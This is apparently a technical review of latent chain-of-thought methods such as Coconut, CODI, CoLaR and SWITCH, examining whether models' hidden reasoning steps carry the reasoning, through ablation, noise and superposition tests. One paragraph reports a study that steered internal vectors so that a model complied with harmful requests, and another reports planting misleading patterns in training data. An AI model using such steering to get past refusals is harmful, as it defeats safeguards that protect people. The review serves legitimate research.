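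Liu and colleagues found a different kind of similarity. They ran six latent steps on each of 20 problems and projected the input vectors into three dimensions. After only two steps, Coconut's vectors for different problems were at almost the same points. A vector that is the same for every problem holds no information about any of them. But a three-dimensional plot can hide differences in the remaining dimensions, so the vectors may still have differed in ways the model could use.

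*Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) offers an explanation. In ordinary training, including pretraining, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it (teacher forcing). A latent step instead builds on the model's own earlier outputs, so each additional step takes the input further from what the model saw in pretraining. On this view, latent reasoning needs compression because only short latent chains stay close enough to familiar inputs.

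They trained Coconut on Google's Gemma2-2B, removing a third of the written reasoning at each stage. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 26.0% after the first stage to 19.4% after the second and 13.6% after the third, slightly below the 14.0% of a model that answers directly. The decline fits their account, but removing written steps could also lower accuracy on its own. Their other three datasets did not show this steady decline. Accuracy on MATH was 9.3%, 6.8% and 10.1% after the three stages, and accuracy on AQuA was highest after the last stage.

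Reinforcement learning can also make chains too long, because a reward that depends only on the answer doesn't penalize extra latent steps. This is why CoLaR's chains reached the 128-step cap when Tan and colleagues stopped averaging the advantage over the chain.

### Right answers that later steps undo

Even a model that has learned to use its budget may reach the correct answer early and then lose it. In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six trained models answer after every latent step. On ProsQA, they tracked the probabilities of candidate categories in a version of Coconut whose vocabulary is the graph's nodes. The first steps added candidates progressively further along the graph, while later steps mostly shifted probability among answers already present. Where the correct answer had formed by the third step, these later revisions fixed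 some wrong answers but overturned some correct ones, leaving little net gain.

The table gives accuracy in percent with a budget of four, five or six steps. In the last column, the number of steps varies by question, up to six.

| Model and test | 4 | 5 | 6 | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI, GPT-2, GSM8K | 36.6 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 43.4 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 48.0 | 54.7 | 55.5 | 55.7 |
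| Coconut, GPT-2, GSM8K | 21.0 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 27.7 |
| CODI, GPT-2, SVAMP | 41.5 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 43.1 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B, SVAMP | 61.1 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 62.3 |
| Coconut, GPT-2, SVAMP | 30.5 | 30.5 | 31.4 | 33.7 |

The suitable number of latent steps differs between GSM8K and SVAMP. On GSM8K, the fifth step helps a great deal and the sixth adds about a point. On SVAMP, whose problems need at most two operations, four steps do about as well as six.

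To choose the number of steps, Chen, Zhou and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a small estimator beside it. Let Gₜ be the expected accuracy if the model answers after step t, and K the full budget. The remaining progress is

Ωₜ = max(G₁, …, G_K) − max(G₁, …, Gₜ)

If the model has already reached its best result, Ωₜ is zero and further steps can't improve on it. At test time the later values are unknown, so the estimator predicts Ωₜ from recent changes in the hidden states and token probabilities. The software then ranks the prediction against a reference set and assigns more of the remaining steps when the rank is high.

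This cut the number of latent steps by 11% to 29%. The largest gain in accuracy was 7.2 points, for Coconut on MultiArith, but on GSM8K the six models gained only 0.8 points on average. The benefit is clearer when the number of steps is similar. GPT-2 with CODI scored 41.1% using 4.4 steps on average, while always taking four gave 36.6%. Always taking five gave 41.2%, so here the estimator saves a little over half a step per question. A simpler rule, based on the model's confidence in its current answer, scored 0.5 to 2.4 points lower on GSM8K but slightly higher on SVAMP and MultiArith.

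Perfect stopping would bring a larger gain. GPT-2 with CODI would reach 47.0% if it stopped at the best step for each question, with the same total computation. That figure is optimistic, because choosing the best step requires knowing the answer, and some answers that are right at one step and wrong at the next are lucky guesses.

### A model that switches modes

The fullest study of a learned switch is *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, a June 2026 paper by Yang, Chen and colleagues. Their model, SWITCH, writes its solution as ordinary text but can produce an entry marker, take some latent steps, and return to text with an exit marker. Inside a latent block it feeds back raw hidden states, as Coconut does. They built it from Qwen3-8B in three phases:

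1. They found the places in written mathematical solutions where the base model was most uncertain about the next token, enclosed them in markers, and trained the model on the result.
2. They replaced the text between the markers with latent positions, two more per stage, up to 16 in each span. Converting all the spans at once worked much better than converting them one at a time. Their explanation is that with only one unfamiliar span, the model can rely on the surrounding text and ignore the latent steps.
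3. They applied reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, well-formed markers and correct answers that used a latent block.

The model learned where to switch. At the marked places, it gave the entry marker a probability of 0.85 after the second phase and 0.48 after the third, compared with about 0.002 at random other positions.

SWITCH varies the number of latent blocks but gives each a fixed budget, because it did not learn how long to stay in a block. The probability of the exit marker was above 0.99 at each of the first four latent steps, for both correct and wrong solutions. Without a constraint, the model would leave every block after one step, so Yang and colleagues impose a minimum of four. Correct solutions that used latent blocks averaged 1.86 blocks and 7.43 latent steps, and wrong ones averaged 1.40 blocks and 5.60 steps, which is four steps per block in both cases.

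The training loss probably explains this. It skips every position whose next input is another latent step, so the only token the model learns to predict inside a block is the exit marker, and the loss never penalises it for predicting that marker too soon. The stopping classifier described above avoids this problem because it is also trained on "continue" labels.

Yang and colleagues report 53.0% accuracy on MATH-500 without the minimum and 70.0% with a minimum of four. The two scores come from different checkpoints, stage 8 and stage 6 of the second phase, so the minimum may account for only part of the gap.

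SWITCH's strongest run scored 79.3% on MATH-500 and 89.2% on GSM8K, close to the 80.6% and 88.6% of the same base model trained on written solutions. On MATH-500, it was almost 26 points ahead of CoLaR, the best purely latent method in the comparison. However, SWITCH still does most of its reasoning in words. It wrote 1,721 tokens per MATH-500 problem, compared with 12 for CoLaR and 2,079 for the model trained on written solutions.

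Reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems on which the model opened a latent block from 81% to 58%. Yang and colleagues report that it also raised accuracy on those problems from 66.7% to 79.3%. But in their log of the run they analysed, that accuracy is 67.8% at the chosen endpoint, and 79.3% matches the overall score of the other, stronger run. After about 1,200 updates, the policy's latent reasoning grew out of control, much as CoLaR's did without averaging. The model opened a latent block on every problem, and the number of blocks rose from about one per problem to 13 while the average reward drifted down. Yang and colleagues used the checkpoint from update 800.

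A test of whether the latent steps matter replaced the vector at every latent position and compared the answers. The second column of scores covers only cases where the model had used latent steps and solved the problem.

| Input at the latent positions | All problems, % | Solved with latent steps, % |
|---|---|---|
| Normal hidden state | – | 100 |
| Random vector of the same length | 72 | 90.5 |
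| No latent steps at all | 70 | 81.0 |
| Zero vector | 42 | 33.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the specific hidden state, but a simpler reading is that the layers handle a vector of length zero badly. The zero vector does great damage, whereas a random vector, which contains no more information about the problem, leaves nine answers in ten intact. Over all problems, scores with random vectors or skipped steps stay close to the checkpoint's normal 72.6%. The second column starts at 100% by construction, so any disturbance can only lower it. Its scores are all multiples of 1/21, so the subset may have had just 21 problems, in which case the random vectors changed two answers and skipping changed four.

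They also attribute the useful computation to the first latent transition, the step from the entry marker into the block. When they applied the output head to the latent states, the exit marker ranked first at every step. The runners-up were varied and related to the problem only at the first step, where they included "inverse", "arc" and "angle" for a trigonometry question. Together with the exit probabilities, this suggests that the remaining three steps add nothing useful. If so, a one-step block should do as well as a four-step block, which is hard to reconcile with the drop they attribute to removing the minimum. The replacement experiments can't resolve this because they changed all the latent positions together. Replacing only the first vector in one run, and only the later ones in another, would show which the answer depends on.

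## Do the latent steps carry the reasoning?

Replacing SWITCH's latent vectors with random ones left most of its answers unchanged. Researchers have run similar tests on Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. The results bear on two separate claims, that the answer depends on the latent steps and that a single latent vector holds several candidate reasoning steps at once (superposition). The answer could depend on latent steps that each hold only one result, or the vectors could hold several candidates that no later step uses.

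To test whether a model's answer depends on its latent steps, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes. If accuracy doesn't drop when they delete the steps, the model has a shortcut that doesn't need them. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a missing or damaged input can disrupt a model even if the original held nothing useful. Swapping in latent vectors from another question is a better test, since those vectors resemble the model's usual inputs but have the wrong content.

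Evidence for superposition must show that the candidates in a latent vector are alternative reasoning steps and that later steps use more than one of them. A prediction spread over several tokens is not enough, because an ordinary language model's hidden state also gives probability to several tokens before one is chosen.

### Removing the steps

Cui and colleagues trained four methods with their usual number of latent steps, then varied that number at test time. On GSM8K, accuracy generally rose with more steps. Llama-3.2-1B with CODI scored 55.6% with all its latent steps and around 30% with none. A Llama model trained to answer directly also scores about 30%, so the latent steps account for roughly 25 points.

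Removing every latent step barely changed the accuracy of Coconut, CODI or SIM-CoT on ProsQA. Only CoLaR fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, and it also fell to nearly zero on GSM8K. CoLaR therefore depends on its latent steps, but even with all of them it scores below direct answering on GSM8K with Llama.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach repeated the ProsQA test on GPT-2 and three models from the SmolLM2 family. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two possible answers, with and without the latent steps. Comparing probabilities avoids a common problem with removal tests, in which a model without its usual latent steps fails to write an answer in the right form. The table gives accuracy in percent.

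| Model | Written steps | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also applied the output head to the hidden state at each reasoning position and compared the probabilities of different categories. In the question about Tom, "terpus" is the correct next category at the first step, "dumpus" is a wrong neighbour and "lempus" is the answer. When GPT-2 wrote out its steps, the correct next category was the most probable at the early steps, and the answer overtook it only at the last step. With Coconut, the answer was the most probable from the start. They conclude that the model finds the answer in one pass and then copies it through the thoughts.

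### Heavy noise

Cui and colleagues also added noise to the latent embedding after the models had finished their latent reasoning but before they answered. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 to each number in the vector. In GPT-2, this noise has a typical length of 100·√768, or about 2,770, while the latent vectors have an average length of 24.4, so almost nothing of the original survives. Much smaller noise tests how precisely a vector must hold a result. For written reasoning, they added the noise to the last token before the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with noise.

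| Method | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, ProsQA | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 → 20.6 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 34.1 → 3.8 | 97.8 → 89.0 |
| CODI | 55.6 → 27.5 | 100.0 → 99.6 | 43.6 → 8.9 | 80.8 → 80.8 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 56.0 → 10.1 | 100.0 → 97.6 | 42.2 → 7.1 | 80.6 → 75.6 |
| CoLaR, factor 5 | 25.2 → 3.3 | 98.2 → 60.9 | 18.4 → 2.8 | 77.5 → 46.8 |
| Written steps | 61.7 → 0.0 | 90.6 → 0.4 | 43.6 → 0.1 | 81.0 → 0.0 |

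On ProsQA, the noise again does little harm except to CoLaR. (For GPT-2 with Coconut, an appendix gives 97.8% under noise instead of 89.0%.) On GSM8K, Llama with Coconut or CODI keeps about half its accuracy, no more than it could get by answering directly. GPT-2 falls well below its direct-answer score of 16% to 19% with every method. Either its answers depend on the latent vectors, or the noise also disrupts the part of the computation that would have produced a direct answer.

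The scores for written steps suggest that such disruption is common. Guessing on ProsQA would score 50%, so a score near zero means the model no longer gave a valid answer. Only one token was noisy, and the model could still attend to the rest of its written chain. The collapse is therefore little evidence of how much the answer depended on the written reasoning, and a poor standard for judging the latent methods.

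Cui and colleagues also looked at which positions Coconut attends to most when it writes an answer. These were all in the question for a ProsQA example, but mostly latent positions for the GSM8K problem about the ducks' eggs. This matches the removal tests, but the evidence is one example from each dataset, and a position can receive attention without affecting the answer.

### Training the shortcut away

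A change in training can make GPT-2 depend on its thoughts even on ProsQA. Coconut's loss includes the final answer at every stage, so the model can learn to go straight from the question to the answer. Cui and colleagues limited the loss in the early stages to the next step after the thoughts. They combined this with their earlier fix of mixing examples from earlier stages into later ones.

| Training | Without noise | With noise |
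|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Earlier stages mixed in | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| Next step only | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Both changes | 93.6 | 4.4 |

Either change alone leaves the shortcut in place. With both, noise cuts the model's accuracy to 4.4%, though a score that low on a two-way choice again means that the model mostly failed to give a valid answer. The two changes together also lower accuracy without noise by about four points. On ProsQA, the shortcut therefore works slightly better than the latent chain meant to replace it, and ordinary training doesn't push the model away from it.

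### Swapping latents between questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, some with written steps and some with Coconut, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then replaced each model's written steps or five latent vectors with those it had produced for another question. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap and the share of answers that changed, all in percent.

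| Model | Written steps | Answers changed | Coconut | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

(The 75.2% for Llama 2 with written steps is identical to Qwen's score and may be a copying error.)

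Swapping in latent vectors from another question changed between 8% and 23% of Coconut's answers but hardly affected accuracy. The vectors therefore influenced some answers, but having the right ones gave little or no benefit. Swapping written steps lowered accuracy far more. A written chain usually leads to a particular option, so a model that follows a chain from another question will often pick the wrong answer. This shows that models follow written steps, but not that the steps are necessary for answering correctly.

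MMLU is also an unfavourable test for Coconut. Many of its questions test knowledge more than multi-step inference, and the models had learned to use their latent steps on rules about invented creatures. The result shows that latent steps can be idle on a task unlike the training task, but not that they are idle on arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer the models. They trained linear classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal vectors, then changed the vectors just enough to flip the classification from harmful to harmless. Changing the vectors at the written steps made Llama 3 comply with 50% of harmful requests, compared with 5% for the latent steps. For Qwen the rates were close, at 11.9% and 9.6%. Attempts to change a model's personality gave a similar contrast. But these tests have little bearing on reasoning, because a latent vector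 could hold a correct intermediate result without encoding harmfulness or personality.

### Misleading patterns in the training data

"Shortcut" can also mean a superficial pattern in the training data that happens to predict the answer. Zhang and colleagues planted two such patterns while training Llama 3 8B with Coconut. In the first experiment, they rearranged the options in MMLU so that C was correct in about 75% of the training questions. On a balanced test, accuracy fell slightly, and about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after normal training.

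The second experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. The researchers gave each training question an extra passage full of information related to the correct answer, but without the answer itself. The model trained on these questions scored almost 100% when a test passage pointed to the right answer, 13% with no passage, and almost zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored just over 60% in all three cases.

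Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the latent steps because the error rate rose from about 20% after the first epoch, when the model still wrote all its steps, to nearly 100% after the second. But the second epoch also doubled the model's exposure to the planted pattern. They didn't test a model that kept writing its steps while training on the same data, and such a model might have learned the pattern just as quickly. They acknowledge that their account of why Coconut relies on shortcuts is largely speculative.

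### Studies that report dependence

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced the latent vector at one step with zeros and counted how many answers changed. They tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1B Llama model and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, zeroing a step changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models, depending on the step. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the rate was mostly below 10%. Coconut's answers changed more often than CODI's, and stronger models' answers changed less often.

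The contrast between arithmetic and general knowledge agrees with the other tests. The rates probably overstate how much the answers depend on the latent steps, because a vector of zeros is an abnormal input. In SWITCH, a zero vector did far more damage than a random vector of normal length. The rates also include wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers.

Li and colleagues then measured how a change at one step affected the model's predictions at each later step. In written reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next. In latent reasoning, the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it tended to run from early steps straight to the last one. This is possible because every position can attend to all earlier ones, so six latent steps need not form a chain of six operations, even though the model computes them one after another.

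Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that the answer depends on the latent steps. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, they describe the early latent vectors as "causal hubs" that control the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed after each kind of intervention.

| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7 |
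| Keep only the first latent vector | 8.7 |
| Rotate an early vector towards one associated with the answer | 21.5 |
| Move an early vector along the gradient that favours the answer | 24.1 |
| Substitute the latent vectors from another problem | 2.5 |
| Substitute the written steps from another problem | 95.0 |

These figures suggest a weaker conclusion, that the model needs something normal-looking in the latent positions more than it needs the right content. Removing every latent vector changes just over one answer in ten, and keeping the first vector prevents only about a fifth of those changes. Substituting another problem's vectors changes just one answer in 40. If the vectors carried the reasoning, wrong vectors should do at least as much harm as missing ones, but they do less.

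The two targeted edits show that changing an early vector can affect the answer. But the gradient gives the direction in which the model is most sensitive, and a model can respond strongly to a change in that direction even if it normally gets nothing useful from the vector. Chang and colleagues also point out that substituting latent vectors from another problem pushed the answer towards that problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written steps. If this counts how often the other problem's answer became more probable, chance alone would give about 50%.

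They present two further results as signs of structured reasoning. First, applying a linear map to the latent vectors gives them a much higher cosine similarity to the hidden states from written steps. But a map that always produced the average written-step vector would also raise the similarity. Second, they trained a function to decrease from each latent step to the next, and it did so in 99% of chains. A function could do this by detecting each vector's position in the chain, without using any information about the problem.

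The tests show that how much a model depends on its latent steps varies with the task and the model. Fine-tuned models hardly use the steps on ProsQA and use them little on general-knowledge questions. On GSM8K, CODI's Llama model loses almost half its accuracy when the steps are removed, and GPT-2 loses most of its accuracy under noise. The comparison with pause tokens also showed that the steps matter more on GSM8K than on ProsQA.

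### The case for breadth-first search

Breadth-first search explores a graph level by level, following all the links from the start before going deeper. Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut does something similar on ProsQA. They stopped the model after a set number of thoughts, made it write the rest of the chain, and recorded the probability it gave to each category it might name first.

In the Coconut paper's example, the question is about Alex, who belongs to four categories. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", another of Alex's categories. A search that followed only "lempus" after the first thought could not have reached "rorpus" through "grimpus". Across the test set, the probability was spread more widely after one thought than after two. The model also separated good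 categories from bad ones more reliably when they were close to the end of a chain, which would explain why delaying the choice helps.

A top probability of 0.33 among four options may only mean that the model has not yet worked out which is best. A model that writes its steps also has a spread of probabilities before it names a category, so the relevant comparison is with that model at the same choice. The measurement also takes place when the model starts to write and can attend to the whole question again, so the spread may arise then and not in the latent thought. If the model can answer just as well after researchers delete the thoughts, as in Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' tests, a search inside them can't explain its accuracy.

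### How superposition could work

Superposition does work in theory. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), whose authors include three of Coconut's developers, studies graph reachability, the problem underlying ProsQA. The prompt, which *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) details, lists each edge of a graph as a source node, a target node and an edge marker. It ends with two candidate destinations and a root node, and the model must decide which candidate is reachable from the root.

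A transformer with two layers is enough. The first layer collects the source and target of each edge at that edge's marker. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose source it already contains, and adds the targets. If V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the root and uᵥ is the vector for node v, the thought after c steps is

z_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σᵥ uᵥ, summing over the nodes v in V_c

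For the question about Tom, the thoughts would contain these nodes:

| Thoughts | Nodes added to the sum |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tom |
| 1 | terpus, dumpus |
| 2 | brimpus, fompus, gerpus, lorpus |
| 3 | lempus, yerpus |

After three thoughts, the sum contains the lempus but not the scrompus, so the answer is the lempus. The model never has to choose among the four creatures that follow from the terpus.

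For a graph with n nodes, this takes at most D thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter, the greatest number of edges on a shortest route between two nodes. The best existing result for a constant-depth transformer with written steps needs on the order of n² steps. This doesn't yet prove that latent reasoning is more powerful, because nobody has shown that written reasoning needs that many steps. A written chain can also be as short as the route if the model picks the right branch each time.

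*Reasoning by Superposition* reports that trained models arrived at a solution like the one in the proof. Its sequel, *Emergence of Superposition*, analyses how training can produce such a solution even though each example shows only one route. Cui and colleagues note that both papers work mainly with simplified settings and that practical systems may behave differently.

### Models trained from scratch

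Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did find signs of superposition in small transformers trained from random weights on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. At the intermediate thoughts, the correct next node had the highest probability, but its wrong neighbours also kept a substantial share. The models' accuracy also depended on the thoughts. The table gives accuracy in percent for models with a hidden size of 768, and the drop in percentage points.

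| Layers | With thoughts | Without thoughts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5 | 13.8 | 80.7 |
| 4 | 96.2 | 16.0 | 80.2 |
| 8 | 95.2 | 53.0 | 42.2 |
| 12 | 91.2 | 34.1 | 57.1 |

Part of this drop may come from training, which taught the model to name the i-th node on the route after i thoughts. With no thoughts, it may name a node near the start, which counts as wrong. This would explain how accuracy can fall far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two destinations.

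The models' width mattered more than their depth. In a further test, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues made the models deeper and narrower while keeping their size at about 15 million parameters. Scores are averages over three runs.

| Layers | Width | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

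The narrow models were less accurate and gained little from their thoughts. No model with a width of 64 or less scored above 68.3%, even with 12 layers. The theoretical construction suggests that this is because a sum of node vectors is readable only if the vectors point in clearly different directions, and a narrower space has room for fewer such vectors.

### Why pretrained models may collapse to one path

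Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of model partly to pretraining, which rewards a model for committing to one next token. They gave the language model Pythia-1B evenly weighted mixtures of random tokens and applied the output head at each layer. The predictions became much more concentrated in the last layers, regardless of how many tokens were mixed. In a copy with random weights, they stayed spread out. Checkpoints from Pythia's pretraining show that this concentration developed gradually, and GPT-2 still had it after Coconut training. Coconut feeds back the last layer's output, so alternatives that disappear in the last layers would not reach the next step.

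Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, saw alternative continuations disappear within a single forward pass. They used Soft Thinking, which feeds back mixtures of token embeddings without training. In QwQ-32B, the prediction after a mixture was almost the same as after its most probable token alone, and very different from that after its second most probable token. When they mixed two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the middle layers' predictions showed traces of both continuations for the first two or three layers before the weaker one faded.

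Soft Thinking's mixtures contain little to superpose. In Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' tests on QwQ-32B, they had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a mixture of two tokens with weights of 0.96 and 0.04. These models weren't trained on mixtures, so their behaviour doesn't settle what a trained latent reasoner can do.

Pretraining is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some of the from-scratch models learned to write complete chains before they trained with thoughts, and they still showed superposition. The pretrained and from-scratch models also had different training objectives. Cui and colleagues made a pretrained GPT-2 sensitive to its thoughts by training it to predict only the next step in the early stages, which is close to the from-scratch models' objective. They did not check whether those thoughts held several candidates, so the effect of the objective on superposition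 is still unknown.

### Latent-SFT's three to four paths

Deng, Pang and colleagues report that Latent-SFT, which uses a pretrained base model, follows three to four reasoning paths at once on GSM8K. They asked GPT-5 to write alternative solutions to the test problems and removed those that were too similar. For example, the egg problem can be solved as 16-3-4=9 and 9\*2=18, or as 3+4=7 and (16-7)\*2=18. They found alternatives for 1,310 of the 1,319 problems.

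They cut each solution m into groups of tokens, one per latent step. Let a(m, t) be the total probability that latent step t gives to the tokens in the solution's group t, counting only the step's 100 most probable tokens. Over T latent steps, the score of a solution and its share of the support are

score(m) = (1/T) Σₜ log(a(m, t) + ε)

P(m) = exp(score(m)) / Σⱼ exp(score(j))

where ε is a tiny constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. The effective number of paths is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

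N_eff = exp(−Σₘ P(m) log P(m))

The value is near 1 when one solution dominates and 4 when four solutions are equally supported. Deng, Pang and colleagues count anything above 1.7 as parallel reasoning, to allow for solutions that overlap. They say that 1.7 corresponds to a split of about 70% to 30%, but that split gives 1.84.

The score averages over the steps, which makes the support look much more even than it is. Suppose every latent step gives a probability of 0.5 to the tokens of one solution and 0.25 to those of another. The shares are then 67% and 33%, and N_eff is 1.89, above the threshold. But multiplying the probabilities over 12 steps, as one would for a written chain, makes the first solution 4,096 times as probable as the second.

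Solutions to the same problem also share most of their numbers and symbols, so a latent step that gave its probability to brackets, equals signs and common digits would support all of them. A step that didn't distinguish between the solutions at all would give the highest possible N_eff. The estimate also rises with the compression factor. Deng, Pang and colleagues take this as a sign of more parallel reasoning, but it could also happen because larger groups of tokens overlap more. Calculating N_eff for the predictions of a model that writes its steps would show how high it goes without any superposition. Without that comparison, three to four is better read as the number of solutions whose tokens fit the latent predictions about equally well.

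### More diverse answers, but no better choice

Cui and colleagues looked for superposition by sampling 100 continuations for each GSM8K problem from their repaired GPT-2 version of Coconut after one to five latent steps. The control generated its opening steps as text with greedy decoding and sampled only the rest. Pass@100 is the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer among the 100. The other columns give the average number of different answers.

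| Opening steps | Latent: different answers | Latent: pass@100 | Written: different answers | Written: pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 | 82.3 | 9.3 | 62.2 |
| 2 | 25.5 | 78.6 | 6.6 | 55.3 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 75.7 | 4.2 | 48.3 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 70.4 | 2.4 | 45.9 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 69.1 | 1.4 | 44.1 |

Starting with latent steps instead of written ones leaves many more answers possible, and the correct answer is among them far more often. But choosing the most common answer gives no real gain over starting with written steps, and a small loss once several steps are latent, because the extra answers are mostly wrong and the correct one rarely stands out.

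The number of different next steps peaked at 20.4 after two latent steps and fell to 15.8 after five. Cui and colleagues argue that this decline indicates pruning, because breadth-first search would keep accumulating possibilities. But the search Hao and colleagues describe already includes eliminating bad candidates. The failure to concentrate on the right answer is stronger evidence against their claim, since elimination should make that answer easier to pick out.

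The control also exaggerates the contrast. Greedy decoding gives all 100 written samples the same opening steps, which excludes any alternatives. Sampling the opening steps as well would restore some of that diversity. Sampling after the latent steps may also produce many different answers simply because the latent vector holds an intermediate result imprecisely. That would raise pass@100 without any parallel exploration.

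Li and colleagues found that whether a model seems to keep alternatives open can depend on how this is measured. They sampled solutions to yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and kept the questions on which a model gave both answers. At each latent step, they recorded the probability of the less likely answer. When they scored the answers in the usual answer format, this probability was low from the early steps on, as if the model had already chosen an answer. When they read the latent state with a separate prompt, the probability stayed high until the last step, when it dropped. With either method, some probability on both answers shows that the model is uncertain, but not that it is following two lines of reasoning.

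### Supervision and diversity

Cui and colleagues infer a trade-off from these results. Stronger supervision discourages shortcuts by tying each latent step to a particular piece of reasoning, but this leaves less room for alternatives. With weaker supervision, the model can ignore its latent steps. A plausible reason that strong supervision limits alternatives is that SIM-CoT's decoder has to reproduce one specified step from each vector, so a vector that gave equal weight to two different steps would incur a higher loss.

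The table shows both sides of the trade-off on GSM8K. "Kept" is the percentage of a method's accuracy that remains under the noise. "Answers" is the average number of different answers in 100 samples when all the reasoning is latent. Coconut's "Answers" figure comes from the repaired version, and its "Kept" figure comes from the standard one.

| Method | Supervision | GPT-2: kept | GPT-2: answers | Llama: kept | Llama: answers |
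|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | weak | 11 | 15.8 | 56 | 10.0 |
| CODI | weak | 20 | 13.0 | 49 | 6.4 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | strong | 17 | 13.6 | 18 | 7.5 |
| CoLaR, factor 5 | strong | 15 | 3.2 | 13 | 7.6 |

With Llama, the strongly supervised methods do keep much less of their accuracy under noise. With GPT-2 there is no such pattern, and Coconut keeps the least. The evidence on diversity is also mixed. CoLaR gives far fewer different answers than the other methods with GPT-2, but more than CODI with Llama.

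The closest comparison is between CODI with and without SIM-CoT, because the two versions differ mainly in the added decoder and have similar accuracy. With Llama, the decoder cuts the share of accuracy that remains under the noise from 49% to 18%, while the number of different answers rises slightly, from 6.4 to 7.5. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI's stronger shortcuts reduce its diversity, since a model that goes straight to an answer has fewer alternatives to keep. If so, supervising the steps can reduce shortcuts without making the answers less diverse.

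## Exact intermediate results and why they are hard to keep

Latent steps affect the answer most on arithmetic, where most latent methods also fall behind written reasoning. One proposed explanation is that a vector can't hold an intermediate result exactly. In the spoons problem, the multiplication uses the 3 from the division, and a vector that is only close to "3" may lead to the wrong price.

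### Checking a step by rule

When a model writes 21/7=3, a few lines of code can do the division and compare the result with the written 3. Checking by rule that an intermediate result is exactly right is called symbolic verification. The check gives a yes or a no and needs no access to the model. It also works for logic, since a program can look up whether "every terpus is a brimpus" is among the facts in the question about Tom. The model then continues from the same written result that the program checked.

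In GPT-2 with Coconut, the result of the division is encoded in a vector of 768 numbers. A researcher can measure the vector's distance from the embedding of "3", or apply the output head and check whether "3" ranks first. But no rule of arithmetic determines how close the vector must be, because that depends on how the model's layers respond to the difference. Even if "3" ranks first, the next step receives the whole vector, not just the 3.

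### How choosing a token removes small errors

Suppose that at the first equals sign "3" should have a score of 9.0 and "4" a score of 5.0, but a small error changes them to 8.6 and 5.3. Greedy decoding still picks "3", and the software looks up the same embedding as it would have without the error, so the error goes no further. A latent step has no such lookup, so the error passes into the next step as part of the vector.

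Choosing a token removes the error in a result only if the error is too small to change the choice. If the wrong token "4" scores highest, the model continues with an exact 4 and calculates 5\*4=20. The reset also needs greedy decoding or something close to it, since random sampling can pick "4" even when the scores are right.

Zou, Xiong and Liu build a theory on this difference in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, published in February 2026. They prove that a written chain ends in the same token with or without noise, provided the noise never changes which token ranks first. This is true by definition, because such noise leaves every token the same, including the last. The theorem doesn't show how often a real model's errors are that small.

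### How errors could add up

For latent chains, Zou and colleagues add random noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d numbers in the vector at every step. They give the expected squared error after M steps as

E‖h_M − h\*_M‖² = (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²) · dσ²

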